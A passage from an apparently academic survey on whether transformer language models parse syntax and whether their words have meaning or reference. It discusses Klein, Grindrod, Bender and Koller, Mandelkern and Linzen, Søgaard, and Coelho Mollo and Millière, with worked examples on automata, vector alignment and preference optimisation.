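Klein's main example is a pair of sentences, "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant." "Fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, which is about how you seem to a fish. A reader finds out which only after "you", and has to build a different syntax tree for each sentence. In a GPT, the vector at "fish" is the same in both sentences at every layer. Klein concludes that a transformer can't connect later words to earlier structure in the way that parsing requires.

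Klein allows that the conclusion could be avoided if a later position contained the structure of the whole text up to that point. But every position would then need room for arbitrarily complex structures, and Klein sees no obvious mechanism for building them. The conclusion is therefore a judgement about what is most plausible, not a proof. Klein archived the paper as a draft in August 2025, unhappy with parts of it but standing by the general argument.

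### Shortcut automata

If transformers have only a linear format, it is puzzling that they write so well. Klein explains this with finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads one symbol at a time, and the symbol and the current state together determine the next state.

A light switch is a simple example. An input of 1 flips it between off and on, and 0 leaves it alone. If it starts off, the input 1, 0, 1, 1 takes it through on, on, off, on. Following the switch takes four steps, one after another. A shortcut is to count the 1s up to each position (1, 1, 2, 3), since the switch is on wherever the count is odd. A parallel computer can do this for every position at once.

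Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers can learn such shortcuts for many automata. Their work builds on a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which implies that a chain of very simple automata can emulate any finite automaton. Each automaton in the chain either rearranges its states, like the light switch, or resets to a fixed state. Roughly, a transformer's attention layers can handle the resets by finding the most recent one, and its feed-forward layers can handle the rearrangements.

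Klein suggests that a language model computes the states of some automaton that could have produced the corpus, and that this automaton need not resemble anything in a human head. Such an automaton always exists for texts of limited length, because it could have a separate state for every possible text. For GPT-2, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, that would take more than 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ states. No model could store that many, so a real model must use a far smaller automaton.

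The proposal makes testable predictions because some automata have no efficient shortcut. Swapping three cups has one, but Liu and colleagues expect none for the mathematical class that includes swapping five. A model should therefore struggle to track a ball through a long list of five-cup swaps unless it writes down each step. Klein also mentions anecdotal failures at reversing strings, though tokenization could cause those by hiding the letters.

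However, the proposal doesn't separate modelling the corpus from modelling grammar. An automaton small enough to fit in a real model may need states that record grammatical structure, such as which subject still lacks a verb. Klein's defence of finite automata also weakens the first step of the argument. Noam Chomsky's case against them concerned sentences of unlimited length, and Klein replies that models handle only finite texts. But people produce only finite sentences too. Klein can still say that trees let a brain do more with limited resources, but a model that can't store 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ states has to economise too.

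### Does the prefix property rule out trees?

Klein's account of the mask contains two technical errors. One is the claim that the order of earlier tokens doesn't affect a masked transformer's output without a positional encoding. This is true of a single layer, but order matters from the second layer on. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, notes that specialists knew this when GPT-2 appeared, and that models with 12, 24 and 42 layers predicted text well in 2019 without positional encodings.

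The other error understates Klein's own case. According to an appendix to the paper, the prefix property is only approximate when softmax comes after the mask, because hidden tokens still add a little to the sum that softmax divides by. But the property is exact apart from rounding, because the mask sets hidden tokens' scores to −∞, whose exponential is 0, so they add nothing to the sum and get no weight. They would add to it if the mask set their scores to 0, since e⁰ is 1. In the example of "keys", "the" and "cabinet", the exponentials visible from "the" are 16.92 and 1, so a score of 0 would give "cabinet" a weight of 1/18.92, or 0.05.

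Even an exact prefix property doesn't rule out trees. As Klein notes, the history of any automaton's states has this property, because adding a symbol at the end can't change earlier states. The same is true of a machine that builds a tree as it reads, and of a human listener, whose brain activity at the second word can't depend on a fifth word not yet spoken. If the property ruled out trees, it would rule them out for people too.

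Nor does a single position have to hold the whole structure. Each link in a grammatical tree joins an earlier word to a later one, so a transformer could record the link at the later word:

| Position | Links recorded there |
|---|---|
| keys | "The" belongs to "keys" |
| to | "to" belongs to "keys" |
| cabinet | "the" belongs to "cabinet", and "cabinet" belongs to "to" |
| are | "keys" is the subject of "are" |

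None of these vectors depends on a later word, but together they contain the whole tree, and attention heads at later positions can read the links they need. The models that retrieved items from lists by pointer, or followed chains of variables, did something similar. A transformer can therefore satisfy the prefix property and still use trees, though experiments are needed to show whether trained models do.

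### Grammar inside trained models

The experiments on subject–verb agreement show that models use grammatical number, but number is a single property, and tracking it doesn't require a syntax tree. Filler–gap dependencies are a harder test. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. In "I know that the man liked", the object is still missing, and "him" could come next.

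Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether Pythia models use one mechanism for seven such constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked". They took a vector s from a sentence with a gap and a vector b from a matching sentence without one, and computed

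new b = b + (s · a − b · a) a

Here a is a learned direction of length 1. The formula replaces b's component along a with that of s and leaves the rest of b unchanged. If a captures the dependency, the model should now predict the end of the sentence instead of "him".

The researchers trained the direction on six constructions and tested it on the seventh. In sentences with one clause, the average effect was significantly larger than on two controls, one of which was subject–verb agreement. But embedded questions and relative clauses benefited less than the other constructions, and the effect was weaker when the filler changed from a person to a thing. The mechanism also didn't seem to transfer between sentences with one clause and sentences with two. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) also describes a pattern in these results in which the mechanism transfers from common constructions, such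 as questions, to rare ones, such as "The boy, the man liked".

This is good evidence that the models learned something more abstract than particular strings of words. It is weaker evidence against Klein, because a single direction may record only whether the verb already has its object, which a finite automaton can also do.

McCoy and colleagues provide stronger evidence against Klein. They gave GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, six tasks, including arithmetic, running short programs and turning sentences into the passive. They replaced the model's vectors for the input, in every layer, with sums that pair each word so far with a role such as "subject noun". Average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. The model did worse when the sum at each position included only the word at that position, so each vector apparently contains information about the structure of the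 preceding text.

Their edits to sentence structure also usually worked. Moving a modifier from the object to the subject succeeded in 98% of cases for adjectives, 89% for prepositional phrases and 96% for relative clauses. Changing only the vectors of the moved words worked much less well, so later positions must hold part of the structure, a possibility Klein considered implausible. GPT-OSS uses rotary encoding, which adds no position vectors to the residual stream, so its layers must have computed these roles.

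These sentences came from templates, and the tasks called for attention to grammar, so the model may rely less on such roles in ordinary text. A result from McCoy and colleagues also favours Klein's view. They examined the vector at the full stop in seven models, where information about a whole sentence might collect. A separate network could often reconstruct a complex sentence word for word from that vector alone. But roles based on word order described the vector much better than grammatical roles did, so it mostly encodes a list of words in order.

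### Revising an earlier reading

Klein's strongest remaining point is that a transformer can't revise an earlier vector the way a tree-building program can move a branch. When a later word shows that "fish" is a noun, the vector at "fish" stays the same. The transformer can only write a correction at a later position, and the outdated vector remains available to every attention head.

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentences that can cause this kind of mistake. Most readers who see "After the politician signed the bill" assume that the politician signed the bill, and expect a comma. If the next word is "was", "the bill" must be the subject of a new clause. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B that affected the choice between a comma and "was". Many were grammatical,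 such as features for objects or for the ends of subordinate clauses, though some reflected irrelevant cues.

Most of the active features favoured one reading, but some favoured the other, so the models had not fully settled on one reading. When Hanna and Mueller asked follow-up questions about the sentences, they found no sign that the models repaired their earlier analysis, relied on it, or built a new one. This fits Klein's picture, but both models are small, and the features explained the predictions only partly. In Pythia-70M, the selected features scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for another, where a score of 1 means that they reproduce the model's behaviour. Psychologists also disagree about whether people consider one reading at a time or several.

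Models may well revise their readings differently from people, but they could still reach the same meaning, just as two programs can compute the same sum in different ways. Klein doesn't deny that transformers represent facts about language and its structure. The paper ends by describing language as a technology for producing new text from old, one that people also use without always deeply understanding what they write. If Klein is right, transformers are poor models of how the human mind handles language, but they could still capture a lot of what words mean.

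### Grindrod's transformer theory

Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, assumes that models interpret sentences and asks what theory of meaning they would then embody. In this "transformer theory", a word's standing meaning is its token embedding, and attention reshapes that embedding into a contextual vector, which is the word's meaning on that occasion. Readers who reject the assumption can still treat the transformer as a scientific model of an interpreter, showing one way that interpretation could work.

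The theory bears on a dispute about how much the meaning of a sentence depends on context. Suppose someone paints a plant's brown leaves green. "The leaves are green" seems true if a photographer wants something green, and false if a botanist is asking about the species. Contextualists think that every sentence can vary like this. Words such as "I" and "this" always need a context to fix what they refer to, but contextualists hold that context can also change the meaning of words without this built-in dependence. The transformer theory implies the same, since attention changes the vector of practically every word, whether or not anything in its embedding marks the word as context-dependent.

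Radical contextualists go further and hold that a word's stored meaning is never the right kind of thing to be part of what a sentence expresses, and is only a starting point for working that out. Grindrod rejects this for transformers because token embeddings and contextual vectors are the same kind of object, lists of numbers of the same length. This reason is weak, because lists of the same length can represent different things. A pair of numbers can give a place on a map or a person's height and weight, and experiments with the logit lens suggest that the same direction often means different things in different layers. Grindrod also cites better evidence, including a study in which a transformer classified documents just as accurately with word2vec vectors as its token embeddings.

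Semantic minimalists hold that a sentence has a literal meaning, fixed by its words and grammar, even if speakers use it to communicate something else. The transformer theory also treats word meanings as complete, but it doesn't obviously include a fixed sentence meaning. The contextual vectors for "Birds fly" change if the sentence follows "London is the capital of England", although its literal meaning stays the same. Grindrod leaves open whether a fixed sentence meaning can be recovered from those vectors.

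The theory also combines two views of polysemy, in which one word has several related senses, as "book" can mean an object or its contents:

| View | What is stored for a word | What context does |
|---|---|---|
| Core representation | One core meaning | Modifies the core |
| Meaning continuity | A region of possible meanings, with no special core | Selects a point in the region |
| Transformer theory | One vector, the token embedding | Moves it to a new point in a continuous space |

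Surprisingly, words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", therefore work in the same way as words with related meanings, such as "book". In BERT, the nearest neighbours of the token embedding for "rock" include "stone" (cosine similarity 0.46), "pop" (0.37), "punk" (0.34) and "boulder" (0.34). The stored vector apparently lies somewhere between the geological and musical senses, and few people would call that the standing meaning of "rock". The difference between related and unrelated senses appears again in the vectors that attention produces. Grindrod cites a 2020 study in which senses that people judged less related were further apart in BERT's contextual vectors.

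The architecture alone doesn't make these vectors meanings. An untrained transformer also stores a fixed vector for each token and changes it in context, but its vectors are random. The theory therefore depends on what training puts into the vectors, and on the assumption that models interpret sentences at all.

It also suits BERT better than it suits a GPT, because BERT reads the text on both sides of a word, while a GPT's vector at a word can't reflect anything that follows. A GPT's last layers also turn each vector into a prediction of the next token. In Klein's example from the original GPT, "when lions eat humans they get a bad", the top token for the final vector at "lions" is "and". If a GPT represents what "lions" means in that sentence, the representation must be in the middle layers, at later positions, or both, and the theory doesn't specify which.

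## Whether relations among words can amount to meaning

Grindrod's transformer theory assumes that a model's vectors have something to do with meaning. Many philosophers who doubt this are disputing what makes a word mean anything, not what the vectors do. Suppose a model trained only on text writes "Gold doesn't rust". A chemist who wrote this would be talking about the metal with 79 protons in each atom. Whether the model's word "gold" is also about that metal depends on what connects the chemist's word to it. The connection could be experience, the word's role in reasoning, its history, or the function of some internal state.

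### Words explained by other words

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The entry for "gold" leads to the entries for "yellow" and "metal", and "metal" may lead back to "gold". The learner could memorise the whole book without finding out which characters stand for the metal. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that language models face a version of it, since a model that relates vectors only to other vectors seems to be in the same position as the learner.

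Harnad's solution was to connect symbols to the senses. A system would store images of gold things and learn which visible features distinguish them from other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation to another. Something still has to explain why a stored image is an image of gold and not of brass. They are right that this leaves reference unexplained. But the sensory link would give the system part of what Marconi called referential competence, because the system could tell at least some gold things from things that aren't gold.

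Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both people. If one reports finding a gold coin, the octopus can reply "Lucky you!" without ever having encountered gold.

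Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail eventually, for instance when someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now give plausible answers to such questions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, so the argument is stronger without this prediction. The rest of the argument applies even if nobody ever notices the switch. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and a communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to convey. Text contains only the expressions, so a learner with nothing but text never observes the intents.

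A model might still infer people's intents, because doing so helps it predict what they write next. But representing someone else's intention to talk about gold is different from having that intention. By Bender and Koller's definition, the model means something by "gold" only if it has intents of its own, and it isn't obvious how to find out whether it does.

Lisa Miracchi Titus argued in 2024 that a language model's behavior is best explained by its sensitivity to the statistical properties of words, not to their meanings. This claim is hard to refute from a model's output alone, because the distribution of words in human writing correlates with their meanings. A system that tracked only the distribution of "gold" could therefore produce the same sentences as one that grasped the word's meaning.

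Experiments on a model's internal states are more informative. For example, replacing one concept's features with another's changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers in the same way in three languages, which counts of neighbouring words don't easily explain. Titus could reply that the features summarise more abstract statistics, but then it is unclear how a sufficiently abstract statistic differs from a semantic property.

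Harnad's symbol grounding problem and the octopus thought experiment both concern what a system receives from outside, so they don't depend on how attention works and apply equally to Mamba, which has no attention layers. How attention works does matter to Titus's argument, which depends on the best explanation of what a model does.

### Meaning as a role in reasoning

In conceptual role semantics, a concept's meaning comes from its connections with other concepts. The word "and" is the easiest case. Anyone who accepts "The ring is old and heavy" should accept "The ring is old", and such inferences seem to make up nearly all of the word's meaning. On this view, the meaning of "gold" comes partly from the inferences from "This is gold" to "This is metal" and "This won't rust".

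Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models learn such roles. They pointed out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although it is hard to find anything in the world they refer to. If words like these get their meaning from related concepts, reference can't be essential to all meaning. People use their concepts when they write, so text provides rich evidence about how those concepts are related.

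Of all the theories, this one allows learned relations to explain the most. The role of "gold" is a lasting pattern in what the model would infer across many sentences, and it depends on the feed-forward layers and embeddings as well as on attention. An attention weight is more temporary, since in "The ring is gold" a head may connect "gold" to "ring" only within that sentence. Experiments on these parts of the model bear directly on the verdict because they show which inferences it makes and how. A model without attention would still have the same concept if it made the same inferences.

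The first of several objections Millière and Buckner list is holism. If the meaning of "gold" consists of all its connections to other words, then learning one new fact about gold changes its meaning, and with it the meaning of every connected word. A round of fine-tuning would change the meaning of almost everything a model wrote, and no two people would mean quite the same thing by the same word.

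One reply is that communication needs only similar meanings. Another is that only some of a word's connections belong to its meaning. For example, the meaning of "gold" includes that it is a metal but not that its price rose last year. This second reply is hard to apply to language models because they may mix knowledge of words with knowledge of the world, as RoBERTa's embeddings do.

The second objection is that a word's role doesn't determine when a sentence containing it is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the stuff in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Similarly, before anyone knew about atoms, people on both planets could have made exactly the same inferences with "gold" while talking about different metals. "This is gold," said of a ring made of our gold, would be true in our language and false in Twin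 Earth's. So the role alone can't connect the word to one metal rather than the other. Ned Block, who developed conceptual role semantics in the 1980s, himself wondered whether a role is the content of a concept or only helps to determine it.

The third objection is about norms. A person who calls a ring gold but denies that it is metal has made a mistake, not just said something unusual. A statistical association between "gold" and "metal" contains no standard of correctness. The edited Llama models' trouble with negation shows how much an association can differ from an inference. Post-training introduces a standard by favouring some answers over others, but people supply that standard from outside the model.

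Block's version also required concepts to link perception to action. Someone who has the concept of gold can go from seeing a nugget to picking it up, but a text-only model receives and produces only tokens. This matters a good deal for "gold" but little for "and" or "justice", so under this theory the same model may grasp the meaning of some words and not others.

### Matching one web of relations to another

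If the relations among words are detailed enough, they might fit the world in only one way. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of Italy" have the same structure, so a learner who knew only these two facts couldn't tell which city was which. The learner could tell them apart by also knowing that France borders Spain and that Italy does not. A large corpus contains millions of such facts.

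Søgaard uses experiments on translation to argue that this can work in practice. Researchers train one set of word vectors on English and another on French, without any translations, and then look for a way to turn one set into the other. This invented example has three words in each language:

| English word | Vector | French word | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| gold | (3, 0) | bois | (−2, 0) |
| silver | (3, 1) | or | (0, 3) |
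| wood | (0, 2) | argent | (−1, 3) |

The distances between the English vectors are 1 (gold and silver), 3.16 (silver and wood) and 3.61 (gold and wood). The French vectors have the same three distances, which match only if gold is paired with "or", silver with "argent", and wood with "bois". Rotating each English vector a quarter turn anticlockwise gives its French counterpart. If gold and silver had been equally far from wood, two pairings would have matched the distances.

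In practice, the vector spaces of different languages match only approximately, but well enough for programs to extract bilingual dictionaries. In one method, a network converts vectors from one language into the space of the other, while a second network is trained to distinguish the converted vectors from the other language's own. Training continues until the second network can no longer distinguish them. Similar techniques have matched text vectors to those of image models, though with a little supervision.

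Søgaard argues that nobody could extract dictionaries in this way if models had learned only syntax or inferential relations, but this doesn't follow. If English and French speakers make similar inferences about gold, two sets of purely inferential relations should match, and matching them would still connect words only to other words. The match with image models is more relevant, but it still connects words only to another set of representations, so Søgaard calls it weak reference, as opposed to strong reference to things in themselves. In Søgaard's view, people also deal with the world through their representations of it, so weak reference may be all that anyone should require.

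The mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper difficulty in 1928. Given enough objects, one can always define relations among them with any structure one likes, so sharing a structure with the world is trivial. Søgaard answers that the relations here aren't arbitrary, because the measure of distance is fixed in advance and the relations have to be recognisable ones, such as "is a kind of" or "is near".

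A match must also help the model succeed, or it could be an accident. Søgaard cites studies in which models whose vectors more closely matched the structure of other languages or of databases of facts did better on various tasks. This suggests that the match helps, but better training could have caused both the match and the higher scores.

Attention isn't necessary for any of this, since researchers first aligned languages with word2vec-style vectors.

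### Reference inherited from other speakers

Putnam's thought experiment about the planets suggests that the connection between "gold" and gold lies partly outside speakers' heads. In the externalist tradition that Putnam and Saul Kripke founded, a word refers to something because of the word's history. Somebody once named a city or a metal, others picked up the name, and later speakers inherited its reference. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this account to language models.

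Their main example is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke, a student, has read a single sentence about Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He has said something false about Peano, even though his one substantial belief about Peano is true only of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

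Experts can also help fix what a word refers to. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they say something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech, because their word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

A text-only model is in a similar position. The form of the word "gold" doesn't determine what the word refers to, but the model's training text contains the word as people used it to talk about gold. If the model counts as a member of their linguistic community, it inherits the reference and can write falsehoods about gold just as Luke did about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that membership matters for reference and experience of gold doesn't, but they don't claim to have proved that the model is a member.

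This lets the model's words refer to things without giving the model referential competence, just as someone can refer to beeches without being able to recognise one.

Kripke held that a speaker must intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Gary Ostertag objects that language models may be unable to form such intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding. When Luke credits Peano with proving incompleteness, he intends to speak truly, and so to name whoever proved it, but he still refers to Peano. Young children also refer successfully without being able to explain what a linguistic community is. At most, a speaker needs an implicit intention to follow everyone else's usage, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have one.

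They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen of text. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. This is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but Izzy is a human being with intentions, so the case does little to show that reference is possible without them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes the related point that externalism doesn't directly imply that models can refer. A speaker can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature, so reference may require intention even if it doesn't require such knowledge.

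Others try to explain how a model's words could have meaning without appealing to the model's intentions. Steffen Koch argues that for proper names and words like "gold", a model's design can replace intentions because it makes the model continue the usage in its training data. Jessica Pepp thinks mechanical repetition is enough. Emma Borg holds that a model's words have their ordinary meanings because the model defers to the linguistic community, though it has no understanding of its own.

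Pepp's view is the simplest, but it seems very permissive. A program that drew words at random from a newspaper would also be repeating "gold" mechanically, so on this view its word would refer to gold. Perhaps it does, and the program falls short in some other way, such as by not saying anything with the word.

The architecture matters little if reference is inherited, since a much cruder program could inherit it from the same text. Tokenization and ambiguity complicate this view. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy point out that models process tokens, and a fragment such as "ax" from "waxwing" has no history of referring to anything. This objection seems answerable, because people write with letters, which don't refer either. Ambiguity matters because several histories can lead to the same token. "Paris", for example, names a French city, a Trojan prince and a town in Texas. When a person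 uses the word, their intention would usually settle which history counts. In a model, the best candidate for settling this is probably the contextual vector, which attention helps to produce.

### Names that have no history

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald defend what they call bibliotechnism, the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, and that its outputs get their meaning from the human texts it was trained on. They say the hardest case for this view is that models seem able to introduce new names, including names for things they have just made, such as the parts of a picture drawn with keyboard characters. Suppose a model draws a map of an imaginary island, marks a gold mine and calls it "Tarrow". The word "gold" can inherit its meaning from human texts, but no earlier speaker used "Tarrow" for this mine.

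Lederman and Mahowald answer that a system has beliefs and intentions if treating it as having them gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour. A model that keeps using "Tarrow" for the same mark on the map may then count as having intended to name it. Bibliotechnism loses some of its appeal as a result, because it was attractive for not having to attribute mental states to models. Pepp suggests that new names require only a more basic ability to have a particular object in mind, and that a model might get this ability from processing its input and its own output.

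In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) adopts a more restrictive view from the philosopher Gareth Evans. On this view, models can use names meaningfully within an existing practice, but they can't be among the people who keep the practice going through their acquaintance with the thing named. "Tarrow" might then become a real name only when users adopt it.

The model's internal workings matter more here than they do for inherited names. If the model tied "Tarrow" to one mark on the map with a label like those Feng and Steinhardt found, and swapping labels made it talk about a different mark, Pepp would have some evidence that the model keeps track of a particular object. That evidence would leave open whether keeping track of an object amounts to having it in mind.

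### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the connection inside the model. On their account, an internal state represents gold if it carries information about gold and a selection process kept the state because it carries that information. Biologists similarly reason that a cell in a frog's eye has the function of detecting flies because frogs with such cells caught more food, so its response to a shadow is an error.

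The first condition is easy to meet. Gold affects what people see, which affects what they write, which affects the model's weights. People also depend on long causal chains like this, as when they learn about quarks from books. The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining selects the model's internal states for predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that predicting tokens is only the immediate function of these states. A state may help predict tokens, or satisfy users, by keeping track of how things are in the world.

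Their main argument is about post-training. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one. A common method, direct preference optimisation, then minimises

L = −ln σ(β [ln(P(a) / P₀(a)) − ln(P(b) / P₀(b))])

where a is the preferred answer, b the rejected one, P₀ a probability before this training and P the same probability now. The function σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Let a be "Gold doesn't rust", b be "Gold rusts" and β be 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of a and halves that of b, the bracket becomes ln 4, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. States that help the model give accurate answers about gold survive, and according to Coelho Mollo and Millière they thereby acquire the function of tracking facts about gold.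 The model can still make mistakes, just as frogs sometimes snap at shadows.

The formula contains the rater's choice but nothing about gold. If the rater had preferred "Gold rusts", training would have pushed just as hard the other way. Suppose raters are right about 90% of the questions in some field and share the same misconceptions about the rest. A state that tracks the facts will agree with 90% of their choices, but a state that tracks what raters believe can agree with all of them, so training would favour the second. *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2026) makes a similar objection, that the model gets its connection to the world from the raters. Training penalises a model for a falsehood only if somebody notices it, whereas a frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry whatever anyone thinks.

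This weakens the argument without refuting it. When raters check their facts, the truth about gold helps explain which states survive. The frog's case is ambiguous too, since its cell's function might be to detect flies or to detect small dark moving things. And when a model is trained on programming problems, a test can run its code and reward it for working, so human opinion has less influence. But Coelho Mollo and Millière's training run is imaginary. To show that a real chatbot meets their conditions, researchers would have to show that training kept some state because it carries information about gold.

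Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that pretraining can be enough in some domains. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so representing the situation can be more efficient than memorising descriptions. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is their best example, though they accept that the result may not extend to ordinary text about things like gold.

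Attention is relevant here only as one way of carrying and using information. Models with different architectures could meet the conditions, and training could determine whether a model with a given architecture does. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states may have contents that don't match human concepts. For example, the state most active at "gold" might track a mixture of the metal, its price and its colour for which English has no word.

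### What images, sound and action add

Many current models take in images and sound as well as text. A photograph of a gold ring has a more direct causal link to the ring than a description does, and it resembles the ring in shape. Harnad would count this as real progress. Such input also supplies one of the two ends that Block's theory requires, and it lets a model name things in pictures, which text alone can't do.

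Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless hold that sensory input and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model trained to match pictures with captions might represent only patterns of pixels. Connecting a language model to a robot doesn't help either if a separate program controls the movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more interested in recent models that learn from images, language and movement together, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. If training rewards a robot for picking up the gold ring and not the silver one, its success depends directly on the rings.

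If a model's words inherit their reference, training it on pictures changes very little. A model that had seen thousands of gold rings could still mistake pyrite for gold, and its word "gold" would still refer to gold because it inherited that reference. Sound recordings are like photographs in these respects. They connect a model more directly to what made the sound but don't determine what its states have the function of representing.

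### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Søgaard sorts the debate by asking whether models have inferential semantics, whether they have referential semantics, and where the reference comes from. The answers could be combined in up to 16 ways, but Søgaard finds only five in the literature and adds a sixth:

| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics | Source of reference |
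|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | – |
| 2 | Yes | No | – |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Structure inside the model |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Chains of communication |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots | Human feedback |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Both internal structure and outside causes |

Bender and Koller hold the first position, Piantadosi and Hill the second, and Mandelkern and Linzen the fourth. Søgaard puts Coelho Mollo and Millière in the fifth, a classification that fits their main argument but not their more cautious argument about pretraining.

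The dispute between the first two positions is partly factual. The first would be right if models had only memorised the inference from "gold" to "metal" as a string of words, but their success on new sentences counts against this. The rest of the dispute is mostly about definitions, since both sides can accept that a model draws the inference and still disagree about whether to call this semantics or elaborate syntax. Søgaard suspects that the two sides largely agree.

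Researchers can test part of the disagreement between the second and third positions by measuring whether a language model's vectors match those of an image model, and whether the language model relies on the matching structure. These measurements can't settle whether a match with another representation counts as "reference".

Søgaard objects that the fourth position is too permissive. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the right causal connection to human text, yet nobody would say it understood English. But Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a model's words can refer, not that the model understands them. Distinguishing reference from understanding resolves much of this disagreement.

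Søgaard objects to the fifth position by imagining a language model so good that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. The original model and the chatbot are then identical, but on this position only the chatbot's words refer. If people copy both files, some copies have meaningful words and others don't, which Søgaard considers absurd. Defenders of the position can reply that two physically identical beings can differ in what their states refer to, which supporters of teleological theories tend to accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Similarly, a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. Defenders could also say that feedback selected the weights by leaving them unchanged, much as evolution preserves an organ that already works.

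No experiment could settle this, because the two files would give the same results in every test. The choice still isn't arbitrary, because philosophers judge theories of reference by how well they explain clear human cases, such as Luke's false sentence about Peano, and then apply the best theory to unclear ones. But a theory designed for people may rely on something that people always have and models may lack, such as intentions.

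Søgaard allows that different words get their reference in different ways. On his view, colour words depend more on internal structure, and proper names on chains of communication. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also accepts that many mechanisms give words their meaning. The examples of "Paris" and "gold" fit this view. A model could hardly work out from structure alone which city people named "Paris", so the name's reference must depend mostly on its history. "Gold" has a history too, but it also has a rich role in reasoning about metals, money and jewellery, and a model can learn much of that role from text.
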